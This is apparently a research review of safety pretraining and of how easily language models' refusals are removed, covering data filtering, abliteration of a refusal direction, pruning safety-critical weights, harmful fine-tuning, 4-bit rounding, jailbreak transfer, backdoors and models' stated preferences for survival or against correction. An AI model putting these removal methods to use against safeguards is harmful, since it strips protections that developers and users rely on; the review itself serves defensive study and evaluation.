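Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, made an early case for addressing safety during pretraining. They trained models with 124 million weights on 3.3 billion tokens. Their best method put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, based on a classifier's score. The model still learned from the bad sentences, but the researchers started all generated text with the "good" marker. This cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

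Korbak and colleagues also took ordinary models partway through pretraining and introduced the markers only for the last half or the last tenth of the data. On a score for leaking personal information, where lower is better, the model with markers throughout got 0.0013, while the models that started later got 0.0018 (last half) and 0.0023 (last tenth). But a later start also meant less marked text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. They didn't test whether further training would bring the bad behaviour back.

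In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on models with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and rewrote passages that scored 1 to 3 as educational text. For example, a page of lynching postcards became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned the worst passages into dialogues in which one speaker refuses a harmful request, and into essays on the ethics of such requests. They also inserted a warning tag at 5% of the positions in harmful text.

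The models then went through nearly identical instruction tuning, which included refusals, and afterwards almost all of them refused harmful requests. They began to differ once the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Each row of the table from the third onwards adds one ingredient to the row above.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
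| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags | about 8% |

Pretraining data therefore affects how well refusals survive harmless fine-tuning. The safer models were also trained on far more safety text, including about 100 billion tokens of rewritten passages, so the table doesn't show that the text had to come early.

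The tags also come with a text generation method, SafeBeam, which at each step discards the half of the candidate continuations that the tag is most likely to follow. Part of the last improvement may therefore come from SafeBeam rather than from more robust refusals.

Maini and colleagues argue that the tags must be present in pretraining, because a model trained with them only during instruction tuning had an ASR of about 30%. But that model had standard pretraining. If it also lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, it should be compared with the first row of the table. In that comparison, the tags lowered the ASR by about 9 points when introduced in instruction tuning and about 12 when introduced in pretraining, a much smaller difference than the one between 30% and 8%.

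### Knowledge the model never had

Training only on the safest text made refusals less durable, but filtering can be very effective at keeping a model from learning something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological weapons. A keyword list flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents. Their stronger filter removed every flagged document. The weaker one did the same in the main stage of pretraining, but in the final stage it kept flagged documents that a small classifier classified as harmless.

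The test used multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The weaker filter cut accuracy from 43.6% to 33.9%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed about half of the measurable knowledge. On a harder version, in which the model rates each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Scores on general knowledge fell by only about one point.

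The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this better than models with post-training defences, which in earlier studies usually failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms. They expect an attacker to find it harder to get good text than to do the training, since the dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make.

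By contrast, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can end a chat model's refusals. A model that refuses still has the ability it is withholding, so an attacker only has to stop the refusing. If the model never learned a fact, the attacker has to supply it. Deleting weights or adding noise can't do that, so there is no fraction of the weights whose removal would restore the missing knowledge. Filtered models do resist tampering, but this isn't evidence that safety behaviour has become entangled with general ability.

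Filtering pretraining data fails when someone puts the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal response to chosen material, prevented this. No defence withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. These failures matter less where the text is easy to find, because a person could read it without the model.

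Adding false information didn't improve on filtering. The researchers mixed documents with deliberately wrong biology into the last stage of pretraining, and the models often scored higher on the dangerous questions, perhaps because the documents made them more familiar with the subject. *DETER* (2026) uses the excluded material during pretraining for updates that suppress the target knowledge, to make it slower to learn later. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents, and that the benefit grows with model size up to about 7 billion weights. It warns that much larger models might learn dangerous skills from the few examples the filter misses.

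O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as agreeing to help with harmful requests, which takes no rare facts. They tested this by fine-tuning two of Maini and colleagues' models on 3,900 harmful examples. The model pretrained on filtered data was only slightly more resistant than the one pretrained on ordinary text, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. They didn't test the full recipe with rewritten text, refusals and tags, so its resistance to deliberate attack is unknown.

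### Text about well-behaved AI systems

Pretraining data also contains a lot of writing about AI, much of it about systems that turn against people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. They generated millions of news articles, papers and stories in which an AI system faces a difficult choice, and made these about 1% of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights.

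The test had 4,174 questions, each with a safe option and a tempting unsafe one. In one question, the model must design its successor and can make it faithful to its developers' goals or to its own. The test measures stated choices, not refusals. The table covers the 2,671 questions for which the researchers had generated matching documents.

| Pretraining data | Unsafe choices by the base model |
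|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% |

Adding stories of well-behaved AI to the pretraining data cut unsafe choices from 40% to 6% even on the questions that had no matching documents, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The advantage lasted through identical post-training. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on these stories then chose the unsafe option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text.

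The evidence on later fine-tuning is less favourable. Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. The rate of unsafe choices stayed about the same, whereas the compression argument predicts that the models would drift back towards their pretraining behaviour. But this happened regardless of the pretraining data, so it doesn't show that behaviour from pretraining lasts longer than behaviour from post-training. When they fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, every version developed emergent misalignment, and none was consistently more resistant.

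### Whether earlier is better

If safety becomes entangled with general ability only when the two develop together, safety behaviour learned earlier in training should be harder to remove. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) supports the general idea that what a model learns early survives later training better, but the evidence for safety data in particular is mixed.

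In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-weight models on 600 billion tokens. They introduced Maini and colleagues' safety data at the start of training for one model, after 20% of training for a second and after 60% for a third. The second and third models saw only safe text until then, and a fourth saw only safe text throughout.

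With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% gave the best result. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked best, probably because the model had longer to link the warning tag to harmful text.

The model that started on safety data 20% of the way through training had it for twice as much of training as the one that started at 60%, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing either. The result still counts against a simple rule that more or earlier safety data is better, since the model with the most wasn't the safest under ordinary sampling. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need stable concepts before safety text can build on them. If so, safety would become entangled with general ability only if general ability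 developed slightly first.

Tice and colleagues found that showing a model stories of well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well as showing them throughout. After post-training, the model that saw the stories throughout made unsafe choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that saw them late. The late version used about a tenth as much synthetic text. The researchers trained each version once, so the gap could be chance. Safety data can evidently be effective even if it is absent for most of a model's general learning, but this doesn't settle how easily an edit could remove its effects.

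### Removing a refusal direction

The closest published test to a weight edit comes from Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*. Abliteration removes a single direction from a model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. If h is one of these lists and v is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the edited list is

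h − α × (h · v) × v

where h · v measures how much of the direction is present and α sets how much of it to remove. This resembles a low-rank edit, but it acts while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

They applied the edit to six of Maini and colleagues' models and counted how many of 50 harmful requests each refused. The model trained on filtered and rewritten text refused the most requests before the edit but stopped refusing many of them afterward. Adding either tags or refusals to its pretraining data reduced this loss, and the model with all the ingredients lost the fewest refusals. We would expect this if varied safety data spread refusal over more directions. With only 50 requests, though, a refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

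The way they found the direction is a bigger concern. They recorded activations for harmful and harmless prompts, subtracted each group's own average, and took the direction of greatest remaining variation. If the harmful prompts score 5 and 7 along some direction and the harmless ones score 1 and 3, both groups score −1 and 1 after the subtraction, so the difference between them is lost. The edit could therefore miss the refusal direction in some models, which would make them look robust. One Qwen 3 model lost no refusals, although earlier work had found Qwen 2.5 highly susceptible to abliteration.

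Sam and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' activations and found that introducing safety data earlier made harmful text easier to tell from safe text. This also leaves some doubt about robustness, because they measured separability in the activations, not in the weights. Greater separability could also make the safety behaviour less robust, since an attacker may find the direction that represents harm more easily if it is distinct.

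### Matched models and the same edits

No published study seems to have measured the sparsity fraction or basin width of models that received the same safety data at different points in pretraining. The pruning half of this comparison is clearly feasible, since *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested Wanda-based weight deletion on four models before and after a new kind of post-training. The original 8-billion-weight Llama 3 reached an attack success rate of 88% with a 13% drop in accuracy, while the retrained version reached only 78% with a drop of nearly 25%.

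To test the entanglement hypothesis, researchers would train several copies of one model on the same text, including refusals and rewritten passages. One copy would see the safety text throughout pretraining, another only in the first fifth of pretraining, another only in the last fifth, and another only in post-training. All copies should finish with the same stretch of ordinary text, so that none is tested right after its safety training. They should also refuse about equally often, and equally firmly, before any edit.

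Researchers need to control the training settings as carefully as the data. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that smaller batches, meaning fewer examples per training step, produced wider basins along random directions. They measured ordinary prediction loss, not refusal, in models with 93 and 170 million weights, but if batch size differed between the early and late stages, its effect could be mistaken for an effect of timing. The learning rate also usually falls during pretraining, so late text moves the weights less unless researchers hold the rate steady.

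Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100 chip, but a first test could use their released models and need less computing. Two of these models were trained on the same 500 million tokens of synthetic text, one during the last 9% of base training and the other during the last 1%, and both then had the same post-training, including refusals. Because both received the text late, and it was about AI behaviour rather than refusal, even a clear difference in how hard their safety behaviour is to remove would be weak evidence about safety data from the start of pretraining.

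In the full experiment, researchers would delete the same shares of weights from every copy, choosing them by set difference with both SNIP and Wanda, and compare the refusals lost with the accuracy lost above chance. They would also move each copy along the same layer-normalised random directions. If the entanglement hypothesis is right, the copies with early safety data should have more overlap between their top safety and utility weights, and removing their refusals should reduce accuracy more. Their refusals should also fail at about the same distance as their general abilities. If timing makes no difference to these results, the durability that Maini and colleagues found probably comes from the amount or kind of safety text, and developers could add it late.

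## Does fragility grow or shrink with model size

If refusals were easier to remove from larger models, safety would become a greater concern as models grew. Testing this requires comparing different sizes within one model family, because models from different developers also differ in data and training. The table lists the comparisons in which researchers edited the weights of at least two sizes.

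| Study | Family and sizes | Measure | Result, smaller model to larger | Refusals look more robust in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Basin width in random directions | Wider | Larger model |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Share of weights deleted for an ASR above 0.9 | 2.41% → 1.72% | Smaller model |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Number of weights in those deletions | 160 million → 220 million | Larger model |
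| Wei and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | ASR after removing 2.3% of directions, with little loss of accuracy | 0.67–0.68 → 0.30–0.41 | Larger model |
| Kadadekar | Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | Refusals lost to 4-bit rounding (AWQ) | 61.8 → 22.7 points | Larger model |
| Orgad and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 14B and 32B | Shortest run of layers to prune to end refusals | 6 of 48 → 7 of 64 | Depends on share or number |
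| Orgad and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B to 32B | How cleanly deletion removes harmful answers | Cleaner up to 14B, then level | (not about losing refusals) |
| Si and colleagues | Mistral, 7B, 12B and 23B | Fall in unsafe responses after deleting 3% of weights | 95% → 82% → 76% | (not about losing refusals) |

The larger model does better in most of the rows on refusals. The main exception is the share of weights an attacker has to delete. Each row compares only one trained model per size, so chance differences in training could explain any of these gaps. The Mistral models are also separate releases, not one design at three sizes.

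### A smaller share, but more weights

Wei and colleagues ran the same kind of search on both Llama 2 chat models. The next table gives the smallest deletion they list that reaches each attack success rate (ASR) on plain requests.

| ASR of at least | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 2 (13B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.03%, about 135 million weights | 1.46%, about 190 million |
| 0.85 | 2.41%, about 160 million | 1.46%, about 190 million |
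| 0.90 | 2.41%, about 160 million | 1.72%, about 220 million |

At every level, the larger model stops refusing after losing a smaller share of its weights, but that share contains more weights. For example, the published figures are 2.41% for the smaller model and 1.72% for the larger one. The larger model's figure would be 1.25% if both models had to lose the same number of weights, and 2.41% if both had to lose the same share, so the published figure lies between the two.

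The larger model also looks more fragile when both deletions use the same cut-offs. Deleting the weights in the top 1% for safety but not in the top 1% for utility removes about 0.65% of either model. The attack success rate is then 0.30 in the larger model and 0.10 in the smaller one. That gap is too wide to be explained by the small sample of 100 test requests, although the search is too coarse to determine the sparsity fraction precisely.

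The refusals in the calibration set all came from the 7-billion-weight model, which may have made safety-critical weights harder to find in the larger model. Scoring the larger model on its own refusals might identify them better, which would lower its fraction further.

The larger and smaller models seem to lose about the same share of their ordinary ability. After the 1.72% deletion, the larger model averages 0.54 on the six multiple-choice tests. Its unedited score is probably close to 0.62, because some of its low-rank edits leave it at that level. If so, it lost about a third of its score above chance, as the smaller model did.

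Deleting a small fraction of the larger model's weights can make it vulnerable to adversarial suffixes. The suffixes in this test came from attacks on 7-billion-weight models, and none of them worked on the intact 13-billion-weight model. After 0.66% of its weights were deleted, they worked 82% of the time.

Neither the share nor the number of weights to be deleted makes removing refusals harder, because a computer deletes 220 million weights as easily as 160 million. Scoring the weights takes time, but Wei and colleagues put a typical run on one graphics processor at 0.2 hours for the smaller model and 0.5 hours for the larger, so by that measure refusals are easy to remove from both.

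A falling share of weights may also have little to do with safety. In the two Tulu 3 models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared, direct preference optimisation (DPO) changed about 1.5 billion of 8 billion weights and 3.4 billion of 70 billion, so the share again fell while the number rose. Rounding could explain part of this, particularly if the larger model was trained with a lower learning rate, as is common. But if late training in general changes a smaller share of a larger model's weights, we should expect the share that supports refusals to shrink too.

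The low-rank edits in the same study suggest the opposite. When 2.3% of the directions are removed from each model (96 of 4,096 in the smaller and 120 of 5,120 in the larger) and accuracy stays roughly intact, the smaller model answers about two thirds of the harmful requests and the larger one between 30% and 41%. The search also found an edit of the larger model with an ASR of 0.91, but it protected only 720 utility directions, compared with 1,220 or more in the gentler edits, and accuracy fell to 0.52. Refusals in the larger model seem to share more of their directions with ordinary text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they sit in a smaller, more isolated set of weights.

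However, the comparison is incomplete because the search on the larger model never removed fewer than 120 directions from each matrix. Removing only six eliminated most of the smaller model's refusals, and nobody knows whether it would have the same effect on the larger model.

### Why a basin can widen while the fraction falls

Peng and colleagues found the wider basin in the larger Llama 2 model but give no number for either width. They suggest that training could aim for a wide basin, on the intuition that a wider one is more robust.

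This result is consistent with the falling sparsity fraction, as putting both in the same units shows. Deleting a share f of weights of typical size moves a model by √f of the length of its weight vector. The deletions that raise the ASR above 0.9 therefore move the smaller model by about 0.155 of that length and the larger by about 0.131. So, relative to its length, the larger model's weight vector can move less in a well-chosen direction before the model fails, but further in a random one.

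Adding weights could widen the basin measured in random directions without making the model any safer. Suppose refusals fail once a model has moved a distance r within some set of k dangerous directions. A random move puts only √(k/n) of its length into those directions, where n is the number of weights, so it has to be r × √(n/k) long to do the same damage. Under these simple assumptions, going from 7 to 13 billion weights widens the basin by 39% if r and k stay the same, even though a move of length r in the dangerous directions still breaks refusals.

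Real models may not follow this picture, since k may grow with the model, but it gives a baseline. If the basin widened by less than the square root of the growth in size, that would suggest that the dangerous directions had become more numerous or closer. Testing this requires measuring the basin's width in both models, along with their capability scores along the same line, to see whether the extra tolerance is specific to refusals.

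### Harmful answers come out more cleanly, up to a point

In an appendix to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad and colleagues compare four Qwen 2.5 chat models. They delete growing numbers of weights that support harmful answers and measure how much factual accuracy each model loses. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, harmful answers and accuracy decline together. In the 7-billion-weight model, harmful answers can be reduced separately, but accuracy still drops significantly. The two separate most cleanly in the 14- and 32-billion-weight models.

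The trend doesn't seem to continue from the 14-billion-weight model to the 32-billion-weight one. Deletion reduced harmfulness on AdvBench requests slightly less in the larger model, which also kept far more of its harmful ability on the held-out HEx-PHI requests. After a fine-tuning attack without harmful examples, harmfulness was 59% lower in the smaller pruned model but only 32% lower in the larger one. The two models did about equally well against several other attacks, including very long prompts.

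The four-size comparison also has a weakness that matters more for the small models. It bypassed refusals by starting each response with agreement, but did not disable them in the weights. In OLMo 3, deletion after supervised fine-tuning worked mostly by making the model refuse more. If the smallest Qwen model has weaker refusals, that would make it look inseparable.

Orgad and colleagues write that the trend "cuts both ways". A developer can remove harmful ability from a larger model with less loss of accuracy, but they argue that the model's harmful abilities share more of their weights, so a targeted change may affect all of them at once. The comparison of four sizes measures only the trade-off between removal and accuracy, so it supports the first claim better than the second.

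This is mostly useful to a developer who wants to edit a model before releasing it. It concerns how easily someone can remove harmful answers, so it doesn't measure how robust refusals are. Harmful answers could become easier to remove in larger models while refusals became harder to remove. Si and colleagues' results don't support the claim that harmful answers become easier to remove with size, since deleting 3% of the weights reduced unsafe responses less in the larger Mistral models.

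### Larger models learn in both directions

Further training can also remove safety, and larger models seem more vulnerable to this. When Ji and colleagues trained safe models on unsafe responses, larger models reverted more strongly. Their theory alone doesn't predict this, because it depends on the amounts of data and not on the number of weights.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews earlier findings on size and reports a similar pattern for data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. Across models from 1.5 to 72 billion weights, the larger ones were more susceptible. Backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger, also survived safety training best in the largest models. But the review also reports that models trained with human feedback became harder to red-team as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion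 weights, and that robustness to jailbreaks was unrelated to size within model families from 7 to 70 billion.

The unfavourable trends may all arise because larger models learn more from each example, whatever its content. The same ability would also help a developer. In Canale's own experiments, larger models generally needed fewer examples to unlearn false answers and risky preferences.

Part of this trend could come from the training settings. AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and in a wider matrix more of these changes add up in each output. Training at the same learning rate may therefore alter a large model more than a small one. Tuning the learning rate for each model size would show how much of the trend remains.

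### A scaling law for the effort to align

Canale's main proposal is to measure how the work of making a model safe grows with its size. The burden is the effort that a given training method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target, and Canale writes it as

B(N) = a × N^α

where N is the number of weights (or another measure of capability), a is a constant and α is the exponent to measure. Each type of risk has its own a and α. The burden can be the number of failures that testers find, the data or compute needed to reach the target, or the capability lost on the way. The experiments so far count data and compute.

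If developers increase safety compute in proportion to model size, it keeps up with the compute needed to reach the target only when α is 1 or less. With α = 0.48, a model with ten times the weights needs three times the compute to reach the target. Each training example takes ten times as much compute in the larger model, so the larger model needs only 30% as many examples. With α = 1 it needs the same number of examples, and above 1 it needs more, which Canale calls alignment debt.

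| What training had to correct | Models | α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on a spam classifier | Pythia, 8 million to 2.6 billion weights | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| False answers | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
| Stated preferences for power, wealth and survival, or against correction | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 |

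The first row is a reanalysis of public data from other researchers, who trained small classifiers against attacks. For the other rows, Canale trained small adapters on released Qwen models, using the same recipe at every size. The results for false answers and risky preferences also held in a second family, Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, though the preference result depended on the smallest model.

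Canale also planted a backdoor in five of the Qwen models. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size. When it didn't, the backdoor remained after 4,096 examples in every model except the 3-billion-weight one, so there was no steady trend with size. The backdoor sat in a frozen adapter that safety training could counteract but not change, which may have made it unusually persistent.

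The low exponents are less reassuring for the largest models. Leaving out models below 7 billion weights raises the exponent to 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for risky preferences. Curved fits give a local slope of about 1 for both at 72 billion weights, with wide margins of error. The result for false answers also depends heavily on the models' starting rates. The untrained 72-billion-weight model already gave only 12% false answers, and the target was 10%. When the target is instead to halve each model's own rate, the exponent is 0.57, compared with 0.09 for the 10% target measured the same way.

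Canale proves that fits to small models will underestimate the exponent for large ones whenever the burden of correcting failures is a sum of several power laws. Suppose the burden is 100 × N^0.5 for one kind of failure and N^1.5 for another, where N is the model's size as a multiple of the smallest model's. In the smallest model, almost all of the burden comes from the first kind, and the total grows with a local exponent of 0.51. At 100 times the size, the two kinds contribute equally and the exponent is 1. At 10,000 times the size, it is 1.49. Researchers who tested only small models would find an exponent below 1 and conclude that scaling helps.

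The burden is the effort needed to train a behaviour into a model, so these exponents don't measure how easily someone can remove its refusals. A model that learns a correction from few examples may lose it just as quickly. The study also doesn't cover refusal, because Canale explored jailbreaks during development but dropped them before fixing the experimental plan. The Qwen tests on false answers, preferences and agreement all use a choice between two options, so some of the training may have taught the models that format.

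### What a size sweep would need

The weight-editing results come from models that are smaller or older than the frontier models of late 2026. Llama 2 dates from 2023, the largest model in the basin comparison has 13 billion weights, and the largest in the table of edits has 32 billion. Canale's largest dense model has 72 billion, but most recent frontier open models are mixtures of experts, which can have ten or more times as many total weights as active ones. The sparsity fraction for these models depends on which weights are counted. If a model has 1 trillion weights, of which 40 billion are active for any token, deleting 200 million removes 0.02% of the total but up to 0.5% of the active weights.

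Outsiders can test only the behaviour of closed models. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) scores the behaviour of more than 120 open and closed models and reports diminishing returns from scale. These scores don't measure how far the weights could move before refusals failed.

A cheap first step would be to repeat the deletion on the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. Borrowing Canale's form, let the number of weights that must go be c × N^γ, so that the fraction is c × N^(γ−1). The two existing sizes give a γ of about 0.5 for an ASR above 0.9, though two points fit any power law and the 0.85 level gives about half that. The candidates make quite different predictions for the 70-billion-weight model:

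| If the number of weights needed | γ | Predicted fraction at 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 0 | 0.24% |
| Grows as it did from 7B to 13B | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| Grows in proportion to the model | 1 | 2.4% |

Settling the trend would require testing more model sizes and controlling training more tightly. Canale recommends at least five sizes that span a hundredfold range, with the same data and recipe. The Pythia family comes closest, with models from 70 million to 12 billion weights trained on the same text in the same order. Its smallest models may be too weak to recognise a harmful request, so researchers would have to screen them out. Qwen 2.5 goes up to 72 billion weights, but its sizes differ in architecture and pretraining settings, and its larger base models already refuse many harmful requests.

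Researchers would give every base model the same refusal training, with a learning rate suited to its size, until all the models refused equally often and equally firmly. They would then run the same search on each, with equally fine cut-offs, because searching one model more thoroughly would by itself lower the fraction of weights found. For each size, they would report the share and number of weights whose deletion ends a set proportion of refusals, alongside the effect of deleting the same number of weights at random. They would also measure the basin width for refusals and for general ability, along enough random directions to give an error bar.

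The estimates would have to be much more precise than they are now. Canale calculates that seven model sizes over a hundredfold range would fix an exponent to within 0.1 only if each size's estimate were within about 16% of the trend. Single runs are too noisy for this. In the search on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, deleting slightly more weights sometimes gave a clearly lower attack success rate. Several training runs per size and a larger set of requests would help.

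The sweep should include a harmless habit taught the same way, such as answering cooking questions in numbered lists. If the fraction of weights holding refusals shrank with model size no faster than the fraction holding the list habit, the most likely explanation would be that larger models store all late training in a smaller share of their weights. If it shrank faster, that would be evidence that size weakens safety in particular.

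## Whether weight-space fragility predicts failures in use

A sparsity fraction or a basin width describes how a model behaves when someone changes its weights, which most users never do. They write in another language, hold long conversations, give the model tasks with tools, or run a compressed copy on a phone. A fragility measure would be a useful warning sign if models that score badly on it also answer harmful requests more often in situations like these.

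### Two models in the right order

The main positive evidence is that VISAGE correctly ranked Llama 2 above Vicuna for safety after harmful fine-tuning, but a useless measure would rank two models correctly half the time. Peng and colleagues published VISAGE scores for six models. Fine-tuning all six would have been a much harder test, because a useless measure would have a one in 720 chance of ranking them correctly. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so even a perfect ranking wouldn't show how models behave when their weights are unchanged.

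### Merged models

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared a weight-space measure with robustness to adversarial prompts. They studied merging, in which a developer adds the weight changes from one fine-tuned model to another model, for example to improve a chat model's mathematics without training it. They tested models on plain harmful requests and under adaptive attacks, which search for wording that works on that particular model.

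The plain test poorly predicted results on the adaptive test, in which the researchers tried several public jailbreak templates on each request. Gemma 2 answered only 2% of requests in the plain test, the fewest of the six base models, but 64% in the adaptive test. Phi-4-mini's rate rose only from 12% to 16%.

To measure how concentrated safety is in the weights, the researchers took each base model's weights and subtracted those of a public copy from which someone had removed the refusal direction. They used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the difference. The effective rank is roughly the number of directions the difference occupies, and a high ratio of the first singular value to the second means one direction dominates.

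| Base model | Under adaptive attack | Effective rank | First singular value ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Robust | 1.013 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Robust | 1.017 | 76.6 |
| Mistral (7B) | Already unsafe on plain requests | 1.018 | 76.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 (two sizes) | Fragile | 1.014 and 1.020 | 89.6 and 68.6 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that none of their concentration measures predicts adaptive fragility across these five models. The most concentrated model is robust, whereas the robust models should have the lowest ratios if concentrated safety were easier to get past. The two fragile Qwen models also have very different ratios. Ma and colleagues left out Gemma because its edited copy came from a different recipe.

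This is weak evidence against a link. With two robust models among five, even a perfect separation in the expected direction would happen by chance one time in ten. The effective ranks also barely differ, probably because of how the edited copies were made. Removing a direction r from a matrix W subtracts rrᵀW, which has rank one in any model. The measure may therefore describe the edit more than how a model stores its refusals.

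The robustness labels are also uncertain. Under an attack that optimises a suffix, Phi-4-mini answered 28% of requests and the larger Qwen model 20%, which reverses their robustness ranking. Ma and colleagues consider this attack unreliable for comparing model families because it worked unevenly with the compute they gave it.

They also tried to predict from the weights how much a merge would raise the attack success rate (ASR) under adaptive attack. With three base models and two added skills, the prediction did no better than chance. A survey of six public Qwen models, all modified to refuse less, gives a clearer reason to doubt weight-based measures. The share of the weight change (by squared length) that lay in the supposed safety directions was 99% in one model and 0.1% in another, yet the two answered similar shares of plain harmful requests, 61% and 63% respectively. The measure detects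 one method of removing refusals but misses others that work just as well.

### Prompts tuned to one set of weights

Peng and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts that worked on Llama 2 or Vicuna often failed once the model's weights had changed slightly. Robustness to inputs and robustness to weight changes are different properties, since a model can keep refusing plain requests under moderate random weight changes and still comply with a few carefully tuned prompts when its weights are unchanged. A new search for prompts that work on a changed copy would probably succeed, so the experiment shows only that the old prompts transfer badly, not that changed copies are harder to attack.

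Jailbreak prompts that nobody has tuned to the model under test seem to transfer much better between models that share their pretraining. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 1-billion-weight models, each pretrained on one of 25 datasets. They used three pretraining runs per dataset and trained two chat models from each run, 150 in all. They then recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

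| What two models have in common | Correlation of their failure rates across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Out of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs. Which prompts break a model therefore depends on chance differences between pretraining runs, so a single fragility score can't predict them. It might still predict how often prompts succeed overall. The pretraining data explained 49% of the variation in that overall rate, the particular pretraining run 32%, and the order of examples in post-training 19%, though all three estimates have wide margins of error.

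### Compressed copies

Chat models on phones and laptops are usually copies with weights rounded to 4 bits, so many people use a model with altered weights without choosing to. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu and colleagues compared the effect of this rounding with that of random noise added to the weights of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. They also added noise to the activations. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) with HarmBench's own classifier.

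| Change | Perplexity | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0% |
| Mild weight noise | 10.4 | 14.7% |
| Strong weight noise | 20.8 | 16.7% |
| Moderate activation noise | 12.3 | 20.3% |
| Stronger activation noise | 15.9 | 25.7% |

Rounding barely affected fluency but nearly doubled the attack success rate. Random weight noise that more than doubled the perplexity did less harm to refusals, so a random-noise test would have made the 4-bit copy look safer than it was. The result depends partly on the judge, since Llama Guard rated the strong noise slightly worse than the rounding (22.3% against 18.3%). *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) suggests that rounding can harm refusals because ordinary quantisation methods minimise the error in reconstructing the model, which doesn't measure whether the model still refuses.

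The opposite shifts that Kaya found in two 4-bit copies also depended on how the response began. Qwen 2.5 became less safe only when its response was given a compliant opening, and Llama 3.2 became more cautious only when it generated the opening itself. No single score for a model could capture both patterns. The models' activations were no better a guide to behaviour, because rounding moved them along the direction linked to refusal even in copies whose behaviour stayed the same.

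Individual responses are also too unstable to count as evidence. An 8-bit copy of either model received a different verdict from the original on about one prompt in ten, even though its overall rate did not change significantly. Researchers therefore have to compare rates over many prompts to test whether fragility predicts failures.

### Sixty-five models with hidden knowledge

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) have come closest to a correlation study, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to suppress dangerous biological knowledge in Llama 3 and kept copies from several points in training, which gave them 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of adversarial prompt and six kinds of tampering with weights or activations.

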